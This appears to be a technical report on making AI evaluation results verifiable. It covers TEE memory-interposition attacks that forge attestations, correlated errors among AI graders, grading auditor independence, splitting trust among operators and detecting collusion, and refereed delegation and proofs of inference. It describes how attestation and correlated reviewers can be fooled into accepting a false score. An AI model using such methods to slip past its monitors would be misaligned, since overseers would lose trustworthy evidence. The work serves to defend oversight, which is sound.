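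Another objection, from Mark Joseph, a former student of Avizienis, was that a voting system fails only when the faulty versions give similar wrong answers. Knight and Leveson also counted cases in which most versions failed in different ways, leaving no correct majority. Joseph's definition covers only integrity, while theirs also covers availability.

According to the reply, a single program failed on 0.07% of inputs on average and a majority vote of three failed on about 0.004%, so voting made failures about 17 times rarer. The individual failure rates imply that voting would have made failures roughly 600 times rarer if the programs had failed independently. In the NASA study, voting made failures about 30 times rarer. Knight and Leveson cautioned that their result concerned one problem and might not extend to others, and their programs had at most 1,004 lines.

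### One technique, several chip makers

In autumn 2025, researchers disclosed three attacks on TEEs that require physical access to the server, because the attacker must add a cheap device to its memory. WireTap worked against Intel's SGX. Battering RAM worked on both Intel and AMD servers with a device costing less than 50 euros, according to KU Leuven, where part of the team works. TEE.fail extended the approach to newer memory and to both companies' latest products, for under $1,000.

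The attack also affected Nvidia's protection for AI chips, because that protection relies on the TEE in the server's main processor. *TEE.fail* (Chuang, Seto and colleagues, 2026) reports that once the researchers had extracted an attestation key from an Intel machine, they could run AI workloads with no protection and still pass Nvidia's attestation. Breaking Intel's safeguard was therefore enough to defeat Nvidia's too, though a buyer might have counted them as separate. The researchers say their results affect nearly all the server TEEs on the market.

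Intel and AMD replied that such attacks fall outside what their products promise. Intel declined to issue a vulnerability number for WireTap and Battering RAM, but said that an optional mode on newer processors adds protection against attacks like Battering RAM. It advised anyone relying on a TEE to understand how well the machine is physically protected. Intel kept this position in *TEE.fail* (2025). AMD said in *SEV-SNP Physical Memory Aliasing* that it planned no fixes for Battering RAM, and in *Compromising Trusted Execution Environments through DDR5 Memory Bus Interposition* (2025) that it planned none for TEE.fail. The security writer Bruce Schneier objected in *New Attacks Against Secure Enclaves* (2025) that physical access is "exactly the threat model secure enclaves are supposed to secure against".

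Whether the companies' answer is good enough depends on who holds the machine. If a university rents a server in a well-guarded data centre, few people can get near it, and those who can have little reason to attack it. But a developer that runs its own evaluation on its own premises has both access and a motive, so an attestation from that machine is weak evidence that the score of 7 is genuine.

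Because the attacks require physical access to the machine, keeping servers in separate buildings under separate operators protects against them better than using different chip brands. That protection disappears in systems that admit any server with a valid attestation, because an attacker with one extracted key can sign false attestations and could pose as several servers at once. Intel has told the researchers that it can't fix the weakness in existing processors with an update. Some users of TEEs have therefore begun to check that a chip is in a known data centre. This requires trusting the data centre's operator, so it doesn't help rival states inspecting each other's hardware.

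### AI reviewers that make the same mistakes

Many evaluations use one language model to grade another's answers. Suppose three AI graders from three companies grade the developer's 100 answers, 12 of which are failures. If all three wrongly pass the same five failures and catch the rest, they will confirm the false count of 7 failures.

*Correlated Errors in Large Language Models* (Kim, Garg and colleagues, 2025) measures how often this kind of agreement occurs. For each pair of models, Kim and colleagues took the multiple-choice questions that both missed and counted how often both chose the same wrong answer. In a set of 71 models and about 14,000 questions, the wrong answers matched 60% of the time, against 33% expected from random choice among the wrong answers. In another set, with 349 models, they matched 42% of the time, against an expected 13%. Models from the same company or with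 the same underlying design agreed more often. One pair from different companies, Google and Writer, gave the same wrong answer on 99.9% of the questions both missed, although Kim and colleagues knew of no publicly stated link between the two.

More accurate models also made more similar errors, even when they came from different companies and had different designs. Replacing weak graders with strong ones therefore reduces the number of errors, but the graders share a larger fraction of the errors that remain. Kim and colleagues also found that a model used as a judge overstated the accuracy of weaker models, especially ones from its own company, because it accepted wrong answers that it would have given too.

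Some of the measured agreement on wrong answers comes from flaws in the test. *LLMs and the Madness of Crowds* (2024) looked at 160 questions that all 37 of its models got wrong, and found cases in which nearly all the models had picked the same "wrong" answer and that answer was in fact correct. Anyone measuring shared error should therefore check the answer key first.

Shared errors can make a majority vote less accurate than the best single model. In *Do Large Language Models Know Colombian Law?* (2026), models that missed a question chose the same wrong option 87% of the time on average. A majority vote of 15 models was right on 84.3% of questions, while the best single model scored 90.5%. At least one of the 15 was right on 98.4%, so the majority outvoted a correct answer on about 14% of questions. This favours designs in which a single dissenting reviewer can trigger a closer look,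 provided that somebody can then tell which answer is right.

### Grading a reviewer's independence

Ghanem and Al-Bander propose that auditors publish three grades from 0 to 3 for every audit of an AI agent. Auditors now usually describe themselves only as independent or not. The principal grade covers who controls the reviewer. The substrate grade covers which technical components the reviewer shares with the system under audit, including the model, tools, safety filters and hosting. The evidence grade covers who could have falsified the records without being detected.

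| Grade | Principal | Substrate | Evidence |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | The system or its operators review themselves | Same model, tools, filters and hosting | The system's own account |
| 1 | Second team in the same reporting line | Different model version, but shared tools, filters or hosting | Logs that the provider controls |
| 2 | Separate organisation, paid by the audited party | Different model family, vendor and tools; at most a shared cloud | Signed records in a Merkle-tree log with an outside witness |
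| 3 | A third party appoints and pays the reviewer, who has enforceable access | No shared AI component, and a separate path to the data | Records that attested code produces |

The overall grade is the lowest of the three. An auditor appointed by a regulator still gets a 0 if it uses the developer's own model to read the developer's summary. If either side won't disclose its components, the substrate grade can't exceed 1. Even the top evidence grade gives no protection if someone has broken the attestation, as TEE.fail did.

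To show why the substrate matters, Ghanem and Al-Bander consider two reviewers, A and B, who miss a fault with probabilities p_A and p_B. If ρ is the correlation between their misses, then

P(both miss) = p_A p_B + ρ√(p_A(1 − p_A) p_B(1 − p_B))

Suppose two reviewers each miss 10% of faults, and ρ is the correlation between their misses. If ρ = 0, 1% of faults get past both reviewers. That rises to 5.5% if ρ = 0.5, and to 10% if ρ = 1, because the second reviewer then catches nothing that the first missed.

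By a related formula, n reviewers are worth n/(1 + (n − 1)ρ) independent ones. Ghanem and Al-Bander cite an earlier measurement in which nine AI judges from seven model families were worth about two independent judges. That implies a ρ of about 0.44, at which even an unlimited number of judges would be worth only about 2.3.

They also apply the common-cause formula to reviewers, with c as the share of faults that every reviewer on the same substrate misses. If each reviewer misses 10% of faults, c could be as high as 4.6%, based on the nine-judge figure. That would make beta 0.46, about ten times the top of the range for varied electronics. Adding more similar reviewers could then never reduce the share of missed faults below 4.6%, while two fully independent reviewers would miss only 1%.

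But 4.6% is only an upper limit. Ghanem and Al-Bander credit this correction to Toeda. Correlations between pairs of reviewers can't distinguish a common cause from faults that are hard to find. If difficulty varies smoothly from fault to fault, the same data fit a c of zero, and nine reviewers would together miss 0.94% of faults instead of 4.64%. To estimate c for a panel of AI reviewers, researchers should plant known faults and count how often three or more reviewers miss the same one.

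Ghanem and Al-Bander then calculate how well different audits would work. In their model, an internal team that uses a second agent from the same model family and reads the provider's logs reports 5.9% of the faults in two of the four types, and none in the other two. An external firm that uses the audited system's model family but has tamper-evident records finds at least 8.9% of the faults of each type. An internal team with a different substrate and attested records finds at least 51.6%.

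These figures come from the model, not field data, and depend on assumed inputs, including that 90% of a same-family reviewer's misses are shared. With other plausible inputs, the 5.9% figure ranges from 2.0% to 15.7%. Ghanem and Al-Bander say that none of the results is evidence about a deployed agent. The internal team's zeros are better supported, since a reviewer can't find tampering in logs that the tamperer was free to rewrite.

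### What diversity buys and what it costs

The obvious remedy is to make the servers different, with separate code, chips and AI models. Whether this helps depends on how many corrupt servers it takes to break the guarantee. Suppose any program has a 2% chance of containing a flaw that an attacker finds, and that flaws in different programs are independent:

| Corrupt servers | Same program on all three | Three different programs |
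|---|---|---|
| All three | 2% | 0.0008% |
| At least two | 2% | 0.12% |
| At least one | 2% | 5.9% |

Running different programs on the servers greatly improves security if the guarantee holds as long as one server remains uncorrupted, but reduces it if one corrupt server is enough to break the guarantee. When three laboratories each hold a full copy of the developer's secret requests, using three different storage programs nearly triples the chance of a leak, because each program adds its own bugs and an attacker needs only one. Knight and Leveson's results suggest that the gains in the first two rows would be smaller in practice, since real flaws are not independent. Knight and Leveson also note that even in hardware, extra components can make a redundant system less reliable than a simple one.

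Running different programs can also provide an alarm when their results disagree. Knight and Leveson describe the Airbus A310, whose flap controls ran two different programs and disconnected if the results diverged too far. In Gothenburg, a railway system turned the signals red when its two programs disagreed. This works where stopping is safe. An evaluation can similarly withhold a score until someone has explained the difference. This causes delays, and also false alarms when programs that are working correctly round numbers differently.

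The main cost used to be writing everything several times, since N versions cost about N times as much as one (Shape of Code, *Reliability via N-version programming?*, 2026). Language models have now made extra versions cheap, and people have begun to experiment with them. If the same model writes all three versions, however, they may all share its blind spots. Using three different models should help, but the correlations between models suggest that it won't remove the problem.

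Using independent products that already exist is often cheaper. The computer scientist John Regehr gives the example of the dozens of compilers for the programming language C. Another way to save money is to vary only the most critical part, which Knight and Leveson thought was more likely in industry. For an evaluation server, that part might be the code that checks and signs the results.

None of these measures will catch a mistake in the specification. If the written grading rule says that an empty answer counts as a refusal, three teams can each implement it without a bug in a different language, and their programs will all report the same wrong result, 7.

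## Appointing separate operators and checking that they are separate

A developer that wants three independent operators can't supply them itself, because all the machines it administers form one trust domain, even if it rents them from different cloud companies. Dauterman and colleagues call this the bootstrapping problem and point out that many academic designs simply assume non-colluding servers already exist.

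The direct solution is to have other organisations run and fully control the other servers, preferably on different clouds and hardware. Few organisations want the job. An operator has to run someone else's program around the clock, recover quickly when it fails, and keep everyone out of the machine, including the customer. It also needs a reputation that users trust. *Flock* (Kaviani, Tan and colleagues, 2024) reports that even the messaging service Signal struggled to find such operators when it wanted to split up its users' backup keys.

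### Who agreed to run the other server

Dauterman and colleagues surveyed the systems that had reached this stage by 2022. One used Prio, the share-adding system described earlier, to produce statistics from Apple and Google's Covid-19 exposure alerts. The nonprofit ISRG ran one server and the US National Institutes of Health ran the other.

Separating the servers made the system harder to set up and test. *Exposure Notifications Private Analytics* (Geoghegan 2022) describes how the partners put the two servers on different clouds, Amazon's and Google's. A program on Amazon's cloud then had to exchange credentials four times to fetch a file from Google's, and a mistake in any account or permission involved could open a security hole that undid the cryptography. A full test required two phones, an intake server and both aggregating servers, which belonged to at least three organisations with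 no shared release process "or even calendar server".

The phones also needed a trustworthy copy of each operator's encryption key. To authenticate these keys, they relied on a certificate authority that Apple controlled. Anyone who controlled such an authority could certify false keys and, if they also had access to the uploads, read both shares. In the protocol that ISRG and others later designed, each client fetches the keys directly from the operators.

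ISRG now offers to act as the missing operator. In its service, Divvi Up, ISRG runs one server and the customer runs the other. According to Divvi Up's blog, ISRG announced the project in November 2020, had raised more than $1 million for it by June 2022 and named its first production user in October 2023, almost three years after the announcement. In *Production Multi-Party Computation Is Here*, Jones and Geoghegan (2026) write that finding an independent second party is the hardest barrier, harder than the cryptography. They work for ISRG, which sells a solution to this problem, but Signal's trouble also suggests this.

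By July 2026 Divvi Up had processed over 4.5 billion reports. The machines are a small part of the cost of running such a service. Geoghegan and Jones (2026) estimate in *Production Multi-Party Computation via DAP* that a second server handling 100 million reports a week costs about $2,000 a month in cloud fees, or less than $5 per million reports.

Firefox is Divvi Up's best-known customer. In the set-up Divvi Up announced in 2023, Mozilla runs its own server and also combines the two partial sums. Mozilla's *Data Collection*, the browser's current policy, still names ISRG as an operator. But Mozilla also writes the browser, so it could bypass the second operator by making Firefox send both shares to Mozilla. Mozilla responds that anyone can inspect the source code.

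Meta used its advertisers as second operators. In Private Lift Measurement, which it announced in 2022, Meta and an advertiser jointly compute how well a campaign worked without showing each other the underlying data. Each has a commercial reason to keep its data from the other, which is a stronger reason to trust that they will stay separate than a promise of neutrality. Even with Meta's resources, bringing in a new advertiser initially took months. Neither operator represents the people whose data the two companies hold.

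Oblivious DNS splits trust between two operators with different roles. When a browser looks up a website's network address, the operator of a proxy can see who is asking and the operator of a resolver can see which site, but neither can see both. Cloudflare, Apple and Fastly drafted the standard. By 2022 the internet providers PCCW, SURF and Equinix had committed to running proxies, so that no company had to do both jobs.

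Many cryptocurrency custody firms split the key that signs a customer's payments among several hardware modules, so that no module ever holds the whole key. At the firms in the survey, however, one company installed and maintained all the modules, and customers could not check how it did so. Such a split protects against a later thief only if the company was honest when it set up the system. Kaviani and colleagues add that many wallets share the key only between the firm and the customer's device, because other operators are hard to find.

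### Checking the code instead of recruiting an operator

Dauterman and colleagues propose a way round the recruiting. The developer sets up all the servers, but on hardware that lets users check what each one is running:

1. The developer publishes the program's source code. It rents servers with TEEs, ideally from different makers, and may run one more server of its own without a TEE.
2. Into each TEE it seals a small framework, the same for every application, together with the developer's public key.
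3. To install or update the program, the developer signs the new code and sends it to every TEE. The framework checks the signature, adds the code's hash to a log and warns users before the code starts.
4. The framework runs the program in a sandbox, a software enclosure that keeps the program from tampering with the framework or the log.
5. A user's software asks every server for its attestation, its current hash and its log of earlier ones, and checks that they all match. Users or auditors also compare the current hash with that of the published code.

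Each log is a hash chain: every entry includes a hash of the one before, so a server can't quietly drop an old entry.

Suppose the developer sends a malicious update to three servers and has compromised two of the TEEs so that they keep reporting the old hash, which begins 7902. The third TEE still works and reports the new hash, which begins 2c62, so the mismatch reveals the update.

Dauterman and colleagues also describe a variant that stores the hashes in Certificate Transparency's public logs, which record website certificates. A lookup took 35 milliseconds on average, but the variant would put extra load on logs built for another purpose.

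They measured the overhead with a program in which each server produces its share of a joint signature. Producing a share took 10.2 milliseconds without protection, 14.9 in the sandbox (46.1% more) and 15.8 in the sandbox and TEE together (54.9% more). Users wouldn't notice an extra 5.6 milliseconds when signing. The prototype ran on a single machine with one type of TEE, Amazon's Nitro, so the test didn't cover the work of supporting hardware from several makers.

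Dauterman and colleagues say their system doesn't defend against backdoors or bugs in the published program. A malicious developer could publish an update with a well-hidden backdoor, and every server would report the same hash for it. The warning about an update comes just before the new code starts, so the servers may leak their secrets before any auditor has finished reading the code. For very sensitive uses, Dauterman and colleagues suggest that the developer give up its ability to send updates. Requiring matching hashes also means that every server must run the same program, so operators can't protect against shared bugs by running different ones. To run different programs and still check their hashes, operators would need a published list of approved hashes.

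Kaviani and colleagues make the more basic objection that the developer still administers the servers and that only the TEEs keep it out. A developer that used a known attack on TEEs could regain full control.

### Letting each user set up the servers

Their own system, Flock, doesn't use TEEs and changes who opens the cloud accounts. Suppose Alice uses a wallet app and wants to split her signing key among the app's provider and two cloud companies. If the provider opened the cloud accounts, it would control all three shares. In Flock, Alice's app opens the cloud accounts in her name.

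The app fills in both companies' registration forms, and Alice enters the confirmation codes they send her. The app then installs a small program in each account, which takes about 16 seconds per cloud. The programs are serverless, so the cloud starts them only when Alice makes a payment and charges only for the time they run. The two programs and the provider's server sign the payment together without reassembling the key on one machine. Because serverless programs can't accept incoming connections, the provider runs a relay that passes messages between them. The messages are encrypted end to end, so the provider can see only their length. Alice logs in once, and all three parties jointly check her PIN or security key.

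Kaviani and colleagues built Flock on Amazon's, Microsoft's and Google's clouds and applied it to eight uses: key recovery, password managers, cryptocurrency custody, issuing web certificates, signing software, sharing encrypted files, private database lookups and detecting outdated files. They timed the five cryptographic components that these uses rely on. On average, requests took 5% longer than with ordinary virtual machines on the same three clouds, and signing took about 30% longer.

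The average makes Flock's relative performance on private lookups look better than it is. A lookup took 170 milliseconds with Flock, compared with 227 for a conventional system that read the database from cloud storage each time. But a conventional server can keep the database in memory, which cut the lookup time to 35 milliseconds.

Flock's cost relative to conventional servers depends on how busy those servers would have been. Flock cost 2.27 times as much per request as servers at full capacity, and 23% more than servers at half capacity. It was cheaper than servers at a fifth of capacity or less, because idle serverless programs cost almost nothing. At its lowest, Flock's cost was 0.68 times that of conventional servers. These figures exclude the fees and negotiations that outside operators would require, which Flock avoids.

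Alice still has to trust the provider in several ways. The provider pays the cloud bills, so it might persuade the cloud's support staff to let it into the accounts. Kaviani and colleagues want cloud companies to rule this out, and suggest paying with virtual cards until they do. The provider can also stop the service by switching off its relay. Most importantly, the provider writes the app, and an app that copied the key before splitting it would defeat the design. Kaviani and colleagues therefore assume that the app is open source, well scrutinised and uncompromised.

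Flock works only when each computation uses public data or a single user's data, so it can't add up many people's numbers as Firefox does. It is also a poor fit for AI evaluation. Flock gives control to the owner of the data because the owner is the person it protects. A developer that reports 7 failures owns the results and is also the party under suspicion. If the developer's software opened the accounts, the developer would control every server.

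### What keeps operators from colluding

None of these designs can stop two operators from talking to each other, but the operators can be deterred from colluding by what they stand to lose. Suppose an operator has a 5% chance of being caught colluding and would lose a $50,000 contract if caught. By the deterrence rule for covert adversaries, it gains on average from any bribe above about $2,600. ISRG has far more at stake because browsers could stop trusting its Let's Encrypt service, which provides certificates for more than 700 million websites.

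An operator's income also affects its independence. Going by the percentages in ISRG's *2025 Annual Report* (2025), Divvi Up brought in 9% of ISRG's income between January and October 2025 and took about 19% of its spending. If total income and spending were similar, customers covered less than half the cost. ISRG can therefore afford to lose a Divvi Up customer, so a customer would find it hard to put pressure on ISRG. But the service depends on donors, who have included Google and Meta.

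One of ISRG's ten directors works for Mozilla and another for Amazon Web Services. A Mozilla employee therefore helps govern the organisation that keeps Firefox's data from Mozilla. An auditor should record this tie and ask whether that director stays out of decisions about Firefox, although the tie isn't evidence of collusion and one director in ten has little influence.

Anyone who can replace an operator can choose a friendlier one. If the developer can dismiss its auditor at a month's notice, the auditor may hesitate to dispute the 7. The contract can instead run for a fixed term, list the grounds for dismissal and require any dismissal to be announced publicly. Control of the software can matter more than the contract, because whoever writes the client program can direct it to another server in the next update. The service still needs a way to replace operators, or one bankruptcy would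 end it. When an operator leaves, the others should create new shares of the secret and delete their old ones, or the departing operator will keep a working share.

A court can order an operator to hand over the data it holds. Jones and Geoghegan count subpoenas among the risks of collecting data on one central server. Splitting the data among operators reduces that risk, but orders to every operator would still expose all of it. A contract can't override a court order, but it can require an operator to challenge broad orders, tell the other operators about them when the law allows, and delete its shares as soon as the total is released. An operator can't hand over shares it has deleted, although a court might order it to keep future ones.

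Collusion to read a secret leaves almost no trace, because two operators can add their shares, 618 and 389, in private and still follow the protocol perfectly. Auditors have to look for other signs, such as unexplained copies of stored shares or payments between the operators. They can also submit a fictitious incident report as two shares. If a competitor later mentions its contents, someone has probably combined the shares.

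Collusion to falsify a result is easier to catch because the operators have to publish the false result. An auditor can slip in cases with known answers and see whether two laboratories give the same wrong one. A shared wrong answer doesn't prove collusion, since honest laboratories with the same software or AI graders also make the same mistakes. Two sets of results that match answer for answer are more suspicious if honest reruns normally vary. A contract can also make operators wary of each other by rewarding the first one to prove that another proposed colluding.

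### A checklist, applied to three operators

Suppose a regulator has written 100 new dangerous requests and wants to keep them from AI developers until test day. It encrypts them and splits the key among a university, an auditing firm and a standards body, all of which must release their shares to open the file. The vendor that built the system promises that the requests stay secret if at least one operator is honest. The regulator checks this by asking for evidence on each point:

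| Question | Evidence | Answer |
|---|---|---|
| Who can log in or reset passwords? | Account lists from each machine | Each operator's staff, plus the vendor's support team at the auditor and the standards body |
| Who can change the code? | Update settings and signing keys | All three servers automatically install updates that the vendor has signed |
| Where do the servers run? | Hosting contracts | The university uses its own building; the other two use the same cloud company |
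| Who tells clients which servers and keys to use? | Client source code | The regulator, which confirmed each key in person |
| Who pays the operators? | Annual accounts | The regulator pays all three, but one developer provides 30% of the auditor's income |
| Who owns and governs them? | Company registers and board lists | No shared owners or directors |
| Who can replace an operator? | The contracts | The regulator, with six months' notice and new shares for everyone |
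| Which courts have power over them? | Home countries of operators, parents and hosts | Canada for the university, the United States for the other two |
| How would anyone notice collusion? | Records of copied shares, planted bait | Each operator keeps its own records, and nobody plants bait |
| What happens if one goes silent? | A rehearsal | The test can't start |

The regulator then counts how many operators each possible attacker can reach. The developer can put pressure on one, the auditor it helps to fund. The cloud company and an American court can each reach two. The vendor can reach all three through its updates, and so can a thief who steals its signing key. The promise therefore fails even if all three operators are honest, and adding a fourth operator with the same automatic updates wouldn't help.

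If each operator reviews and installs updates itself and closes the vendor's support accounts, nobody on the list can reach more than two operators. The university is then the only obstacle to a dishonest cloud company, so it is worth moving the standards body to another host. The regulator should also plant bait and have an outsider inspect the records of copied shares.

The last row gives the regulator a reason to let any two operators open the file, since one power cut then couldn't postpone the test. But if the regulator does this before the standards body has moved, the cloud company can read all 100 requests without the university's share.

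## Running one AI computation on several providers and settling disagreements

Suppose the developer gives its model and its 100 requests to two providers. Provider A reports 12 failures and provider B reports 7. One honest provider is enough to expose a false score, but only if somebody can tell which provider is honest. The client is using providers because it lacks the computing power to run the whole evaluation itself, so it can't settle the disagreement that way.

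Refereed delegation avoids this problem by giving the same computation to several servers. If they disagree, a weak referee, who can do only a tiny part of the work, finds out which one is wrong. Theorists had studied weak judges with competing provers since the late 1980s. In *Practical delegation of computation using multiple servers* (2011), Canetti, Riva and Rothblum applied the idea to ordinary software and built a prototype, Quin, that handled Windows programs on commercial clouds.

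### The step where two servers part

A program takes a computer from one state to the next in small steps. If two servers start in the same state and end in different ones, there must be a first step after which their states differ. Both entered that step in the same state, so at least one of them did it wrongly, and the referee can find out which by running that step itself.

Suppose the program starts with 1 and, at each of eight steps, multiplies by 3 and drops the hundreds:

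| After step | 0 | 1 | 2 | 3 | 4 | 5 | 6 | 7 | 8 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Server A | 1 | 3 | 9 | 27 | 81 | 43 | 29 | 87 | 61 |
| Server B | 1 | 3 | 9 | 27 | 81 | 44 | 32 | 96 | 88 |

The referee starts with only the final answers, 61 from server A and 88 from server B. It asks for the number after step 4, and both servers return 81. After step 6 they return 29 and 32, and after step 5 they return 43 and 44, so they first disagree at step 5. The referee repeats that step by multiplying 81 by 3 and dropping the hundreds from 243, which leaves 43 and shows that server B, which gave 44, is wrong.

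Each question halves the range, so a program with a billion steps takes about 30 questions. In a real program, the state is everything in the computer's memory, and the servers answer with a hash of it instead of the contents. *Refereed delegation of computation* (2013), the later journal paper, shows that this works for any efficiently computable function if the hash function is secure. If the hash is the root of a Merkle tree over the memory, a server can show the referee only the few values that the disputed step reads, with an inclusion proof for each.

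The referee also needs a deadline for each answer. Otherwise a server that is about to lose could simply stop replying.

### Verde's first phase: the training step

Protocols built for ordinary processors are a poor fit for AI, because the state of a large model fills many gigabytes and a single training step involves an enormous number of parallel GPU operations. *Verde*, a 2025 paper by Arun, St. Arnaud and colleagues, most of them at the company Gensyn AI, adapts refereed delegation to neural networks. Its protocol covers both training and inference, which means running a finished model.

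During training, each provider saves checkpoints, which are copies of the model's weights and optimizer state (the extra numbers the training method keeps between steps). Hashing every step would take too long. Arun and colleagues measured about 15 seconds to hash one checkpoint of Llama-8B, a model with 8 billion parameters, on the computer they used. At that rate, hashing every step of an 8,000-step run would take 33 hours, while hashing 20 checkpoints takes five minutes.

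Suppose A and B each train such a model for 8,000 steps and end up with different weights. The referee finds the disputed step in three rounds:

1. Both providers send the hashes of the 20 checkpoints they saved during training, one every 400 steps. The hashes match up to step 4,800 and differ at step 5,200.
2. Both go back to their saved checkpoint at step 4,800 and repeat the next 400 steps, this time saving a checkpoint every 20 steps. The new hashes match at step 4,960 and differ at step 4,980.
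3. Both repeat those 20 steps and hash every one. The hashes match after step 4,972 and differ after step 4,973.

Each provider has repeated 420 steps, or 5.25% of the run, and sent 60 short hashes. If it has to run step 4,973 again for the next phase, the share rises to 5.26%. With N checkpoints per level, the repeated share is 1/N + 1/N² + 1/N³ and so on, which stays under 6% for N = 20. Raising N to 100 lowers the share to about 1% but increases storage for Llama-8B from a few hundred gigabytes to a few terabytes.

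### Verde's second phase: the operator

To run step 4,973 itself, the referee would need the whole checkpoint and a machine large enough to train the model, so Verde narrows the dispute further. A training step is a graph of operators, such as matrix multiplications, in which the output of one is the input of the next. For every operator, each provider makes a record of what the operator is, where its inputs come from, where its outputs go, and the hashes of those inputs and outputs.

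Both providers send the hashes of these records in an agreed order. A provider might try to invent a more convenient set of records at this point. To prevent this, Verde defines a checkpoint's hash as the root of a Merkle tree over the records of the step that produced it. The referee recomputes the root and compares it with the hash from the first phase. It then finds the first record on which A and B differ, asks both to reveal it, and decides as follows:

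- The records describe a different operator or different connections. The referee knows which model the client ordered, so it can see whose graph is wrong.
- The records give a different hash for an input. If the input comes from the training data or the previous checkpoint, the referee asks for an inclusion proof, which only the honest provider can produce. If it comes from an earlier operator, the referee looks at that operator's record, on which both providers agree.
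- Only the output differs. The referee obtains the inputs and recomputes this one operator.

The inclusion proof exposes B if it replaced a training document with a poisoned one, but to catch B skipping a multiplication and making up the result, the referee has to do the multiplication. Arun and colleagues estimate that running a single operator takes about a hundredth of the compute needed to run the model. If an operator is large, the referee can split it into smaller ones and narrow the dispute again.

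For the developer's evaluation, the referee first compares the hashes of the 100 answers. If answer 31 is the first that differs, the referee finds the first word where the two versions differ, and then the first operator in computing that word where the results differ. If all the answers match and only the grades differ, the referee examines the grading in the same way.

This works only if honest providers get bit-for-bit identical results, which different GPUs normally don't produce. Arun and colleagues therefore also wrote RepOps, a library that fixes the order of the arithmetic. Without it, the referee might rule against an honest provider because of a rounding difference.

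### What one honest provider guarantees

If at least one provider is honest, the referee accepts its output and proves that every provider with a different output is wrong, however many of them there are.

*Trust, but Verify* (Yuan, Snewin and colleagues, 2025) instead relies on the majority to check machines in Gaia, a network in which individuals serve AI models from their own computers. Validators put the same questions to all the machines that should be running a given model and look for any whose answers are far from the rest. In a test with three models, the average distance between two models' answers was 32 to 65 times the largest scatter within any one model. The method doesn't need checkpoints or identical arithmetic. But it depends on most machines being honest, because if 99 of 100 operators switch to the same cheaper model, the validators will flag the one operator still running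 the correct model.

Verde's guarantee fails if every provider is corrupt. If nine corrupt providers return nine different wrong results, the referee proves eight of them wrong and accepts the ninth. If all nine return the same wrong result, no dispute begins. A client who sees no disputes for years therefore can't tell whether the providers are honest or are all returning the same wrong results. For this reason, Arun and colleagues call for a broad supply of providers that are unlikely to collude or to share faults, as providers using the same data centre might.

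Each provider also needs the full model and data, which rules out refereed delegation for many commercial models. Song (2026) points out in *FlashProve-Next* that when a company keeps its weights secret, no honest second provider has a copy for a referee to consult.

### Two runs or one proof

A cryptographic proof removes the need for a second provider. The provider that runs the model also produces the proof, a file that anyone can check with comparatively little work. The provider can't feasibly produce a convincing proof of a false result. But in early 2025 Arun and colleagues estimated that producing a proof takes at least 10,000 times as much work as the computation itself. They cited a proving time of more than a minute for one pass through a model with 125 million parameters.

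For inference, most of that gap closed in 2026. In November, Anthropic and academic and industry partners released FlashProve, which proves replies from Llama 4 Maverick, a model that has 400 billion parameters and uses about 17 billion of them for each token (a word or part of a word). Help Net Security's *Anthropic open-sources FlashProve, its provable inference prototype for MoE models* (2026) reports that one H100 GPU proves about 110 tokens a second, and that a proof takes about 17 seconds to check on ordinary processors. FlashProve used about 72 times as much GPU time as the model needs in ordinary use, and 94 times as much under the heaviest load. At 110 tokens a second, it can prove 1,000 tokens in about nine seconds. An earlier system, VerInf, took 14.3 hours to prove the same number of tokens from the same model, according to Infobae's *Anthropic creó un sistema que permite comprobar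 qué modelo de IA escribió* (2026).

Solberg (2026), in *Sable*, describes a system that proves 4,096 tokens from a 32-billion-parameter model in 92.5 seconds on one GPU. That is 50 times as long as Solberg's own software takes to run the model, and about 90 times as long as a faster standard set-up takes. (Overhead figures always depend on what the proof is compared with. For another model, which Solberg's software runs slowly, the ratio is only 17.)

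Replication requires at least two runs. RepOps made Llama models 58% to 98% slower on the larger GPUs that Arun and colleagues tested, so two runs take 3.2 to 4 times as much computing time as one ordinary run. Proofs therefore take roughly 20 to 30 times as much computing time as replication, whereas the 2025 estimate implied a factor of several thousand. The true ratio is probably lower, because RepOps worked only with 32-bit numbers, while the FlashProve comparison used a much faster 8-bit set-up.

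| | Cost relative to one ordinary run | Needs a second honest operator |
|---|---|---|
| Two providers with RepOps | 3.2 to 4 | Yes, if the first is corrupt |
| FlashProve | 72 to 94 | No |
| Sable | 50 to 90 | No |
| Proofs as of early 2025, according to Arun and colleagues | 10,000 or more | No |

Whether a factor of 90 is too much depends on the size of the job. Solberg puts the cost of a 4,096-token proof at 6.4 cents. If each of the developer's 100 requests is that long, proving the whole evaluation costs $6.40, far less than the staff time needed to recruit a second provider. A chat service with millions of users could not afford the same factor.

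The 2026 systems have other limitations. Their proofs cover a version of the model that calculates with whole numbers, so they apply to the model a customer is using only if the provider serves that version. Sable's version and the original model ranked different next tokens first at 13.7% of positions in a standard text, although Sable's version scored only 1.4 and 0.6 percentage points lower on two common tests. FlashProve handles at most 1,024 tokens at a time and doesn't cover replies that involve random sampling. FlashProve keeps the weights secret, but Solberg estimates that about 20,000 Sable proofs would reveal them, so Sable suits models whose weights are already public.

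Song's alternative proves facts about the ordinary floating-point run, but checks only a random sample of it. With its default settings, a provider could skip just under half the computation and still pass. One proof for a model with only 0.6 billion parameters took 450 seconds of GPU time. *Towards Verifiable AI with Lightweight Cryptographic Proofs of Inference* (2026) gives up more certainty for more speed. Its provider commits to a run of a 7-billion-parameter model in 5.8 milliseconds and later opens a few randomly chosen parts. A full proof for the same model took 388 seconds with zkLLM, an older system.

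For verifying training, replication is still more practical than cryptographic proofs. *zkLLMPoT* (2026) reports that proving the computation on 512 tokens takes between 15.7 and 130.6 seconds for models of 0.125 to 13 billion parameters, and a large training run processes trillions of tokens. Having two providers train the same model doubles the cost, which is expensive but possible.

### Providers that copy

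A provider can break the guarantee without wanting to falsify the result. Suppose B is paid the same whether or not it does the work, so it waits for A's answer and repeats it to save the cost of the computation. The client then pays for two runs and receives one. If A is honest, nobody notices the copying. If A reports a false 7, B reports 7 as well and no dispute begins.

The remedy is to make both providers publish commitments to their results before either reveals anything. Gaia's network has a similar safeguard, in which validators post findings that stay encrypted for a set time.

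For this to work, each commitment must include the provider's name. Otherwise, B can publish A's commitment as its own, wait for A to reveal, and repeat what A reveals. The commitment should also cover the complete answers and checkpoints, which B can't guess, rather than only a score, which it could. For example, a model that failed 12 of 100 requests last month will probably fail about 12 this month.

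Commitments don't help if A privately sends B its files before the deadline. The client can discourage this through its payment terms. Suppose the computation costs each provider $10, and each is offered a $30 fee and puts down a $100 deposit. If the results match, both get their fee. If they differ, the referee determines which provider is wrong, and that provider gets no fee and loses its deposit to the other.

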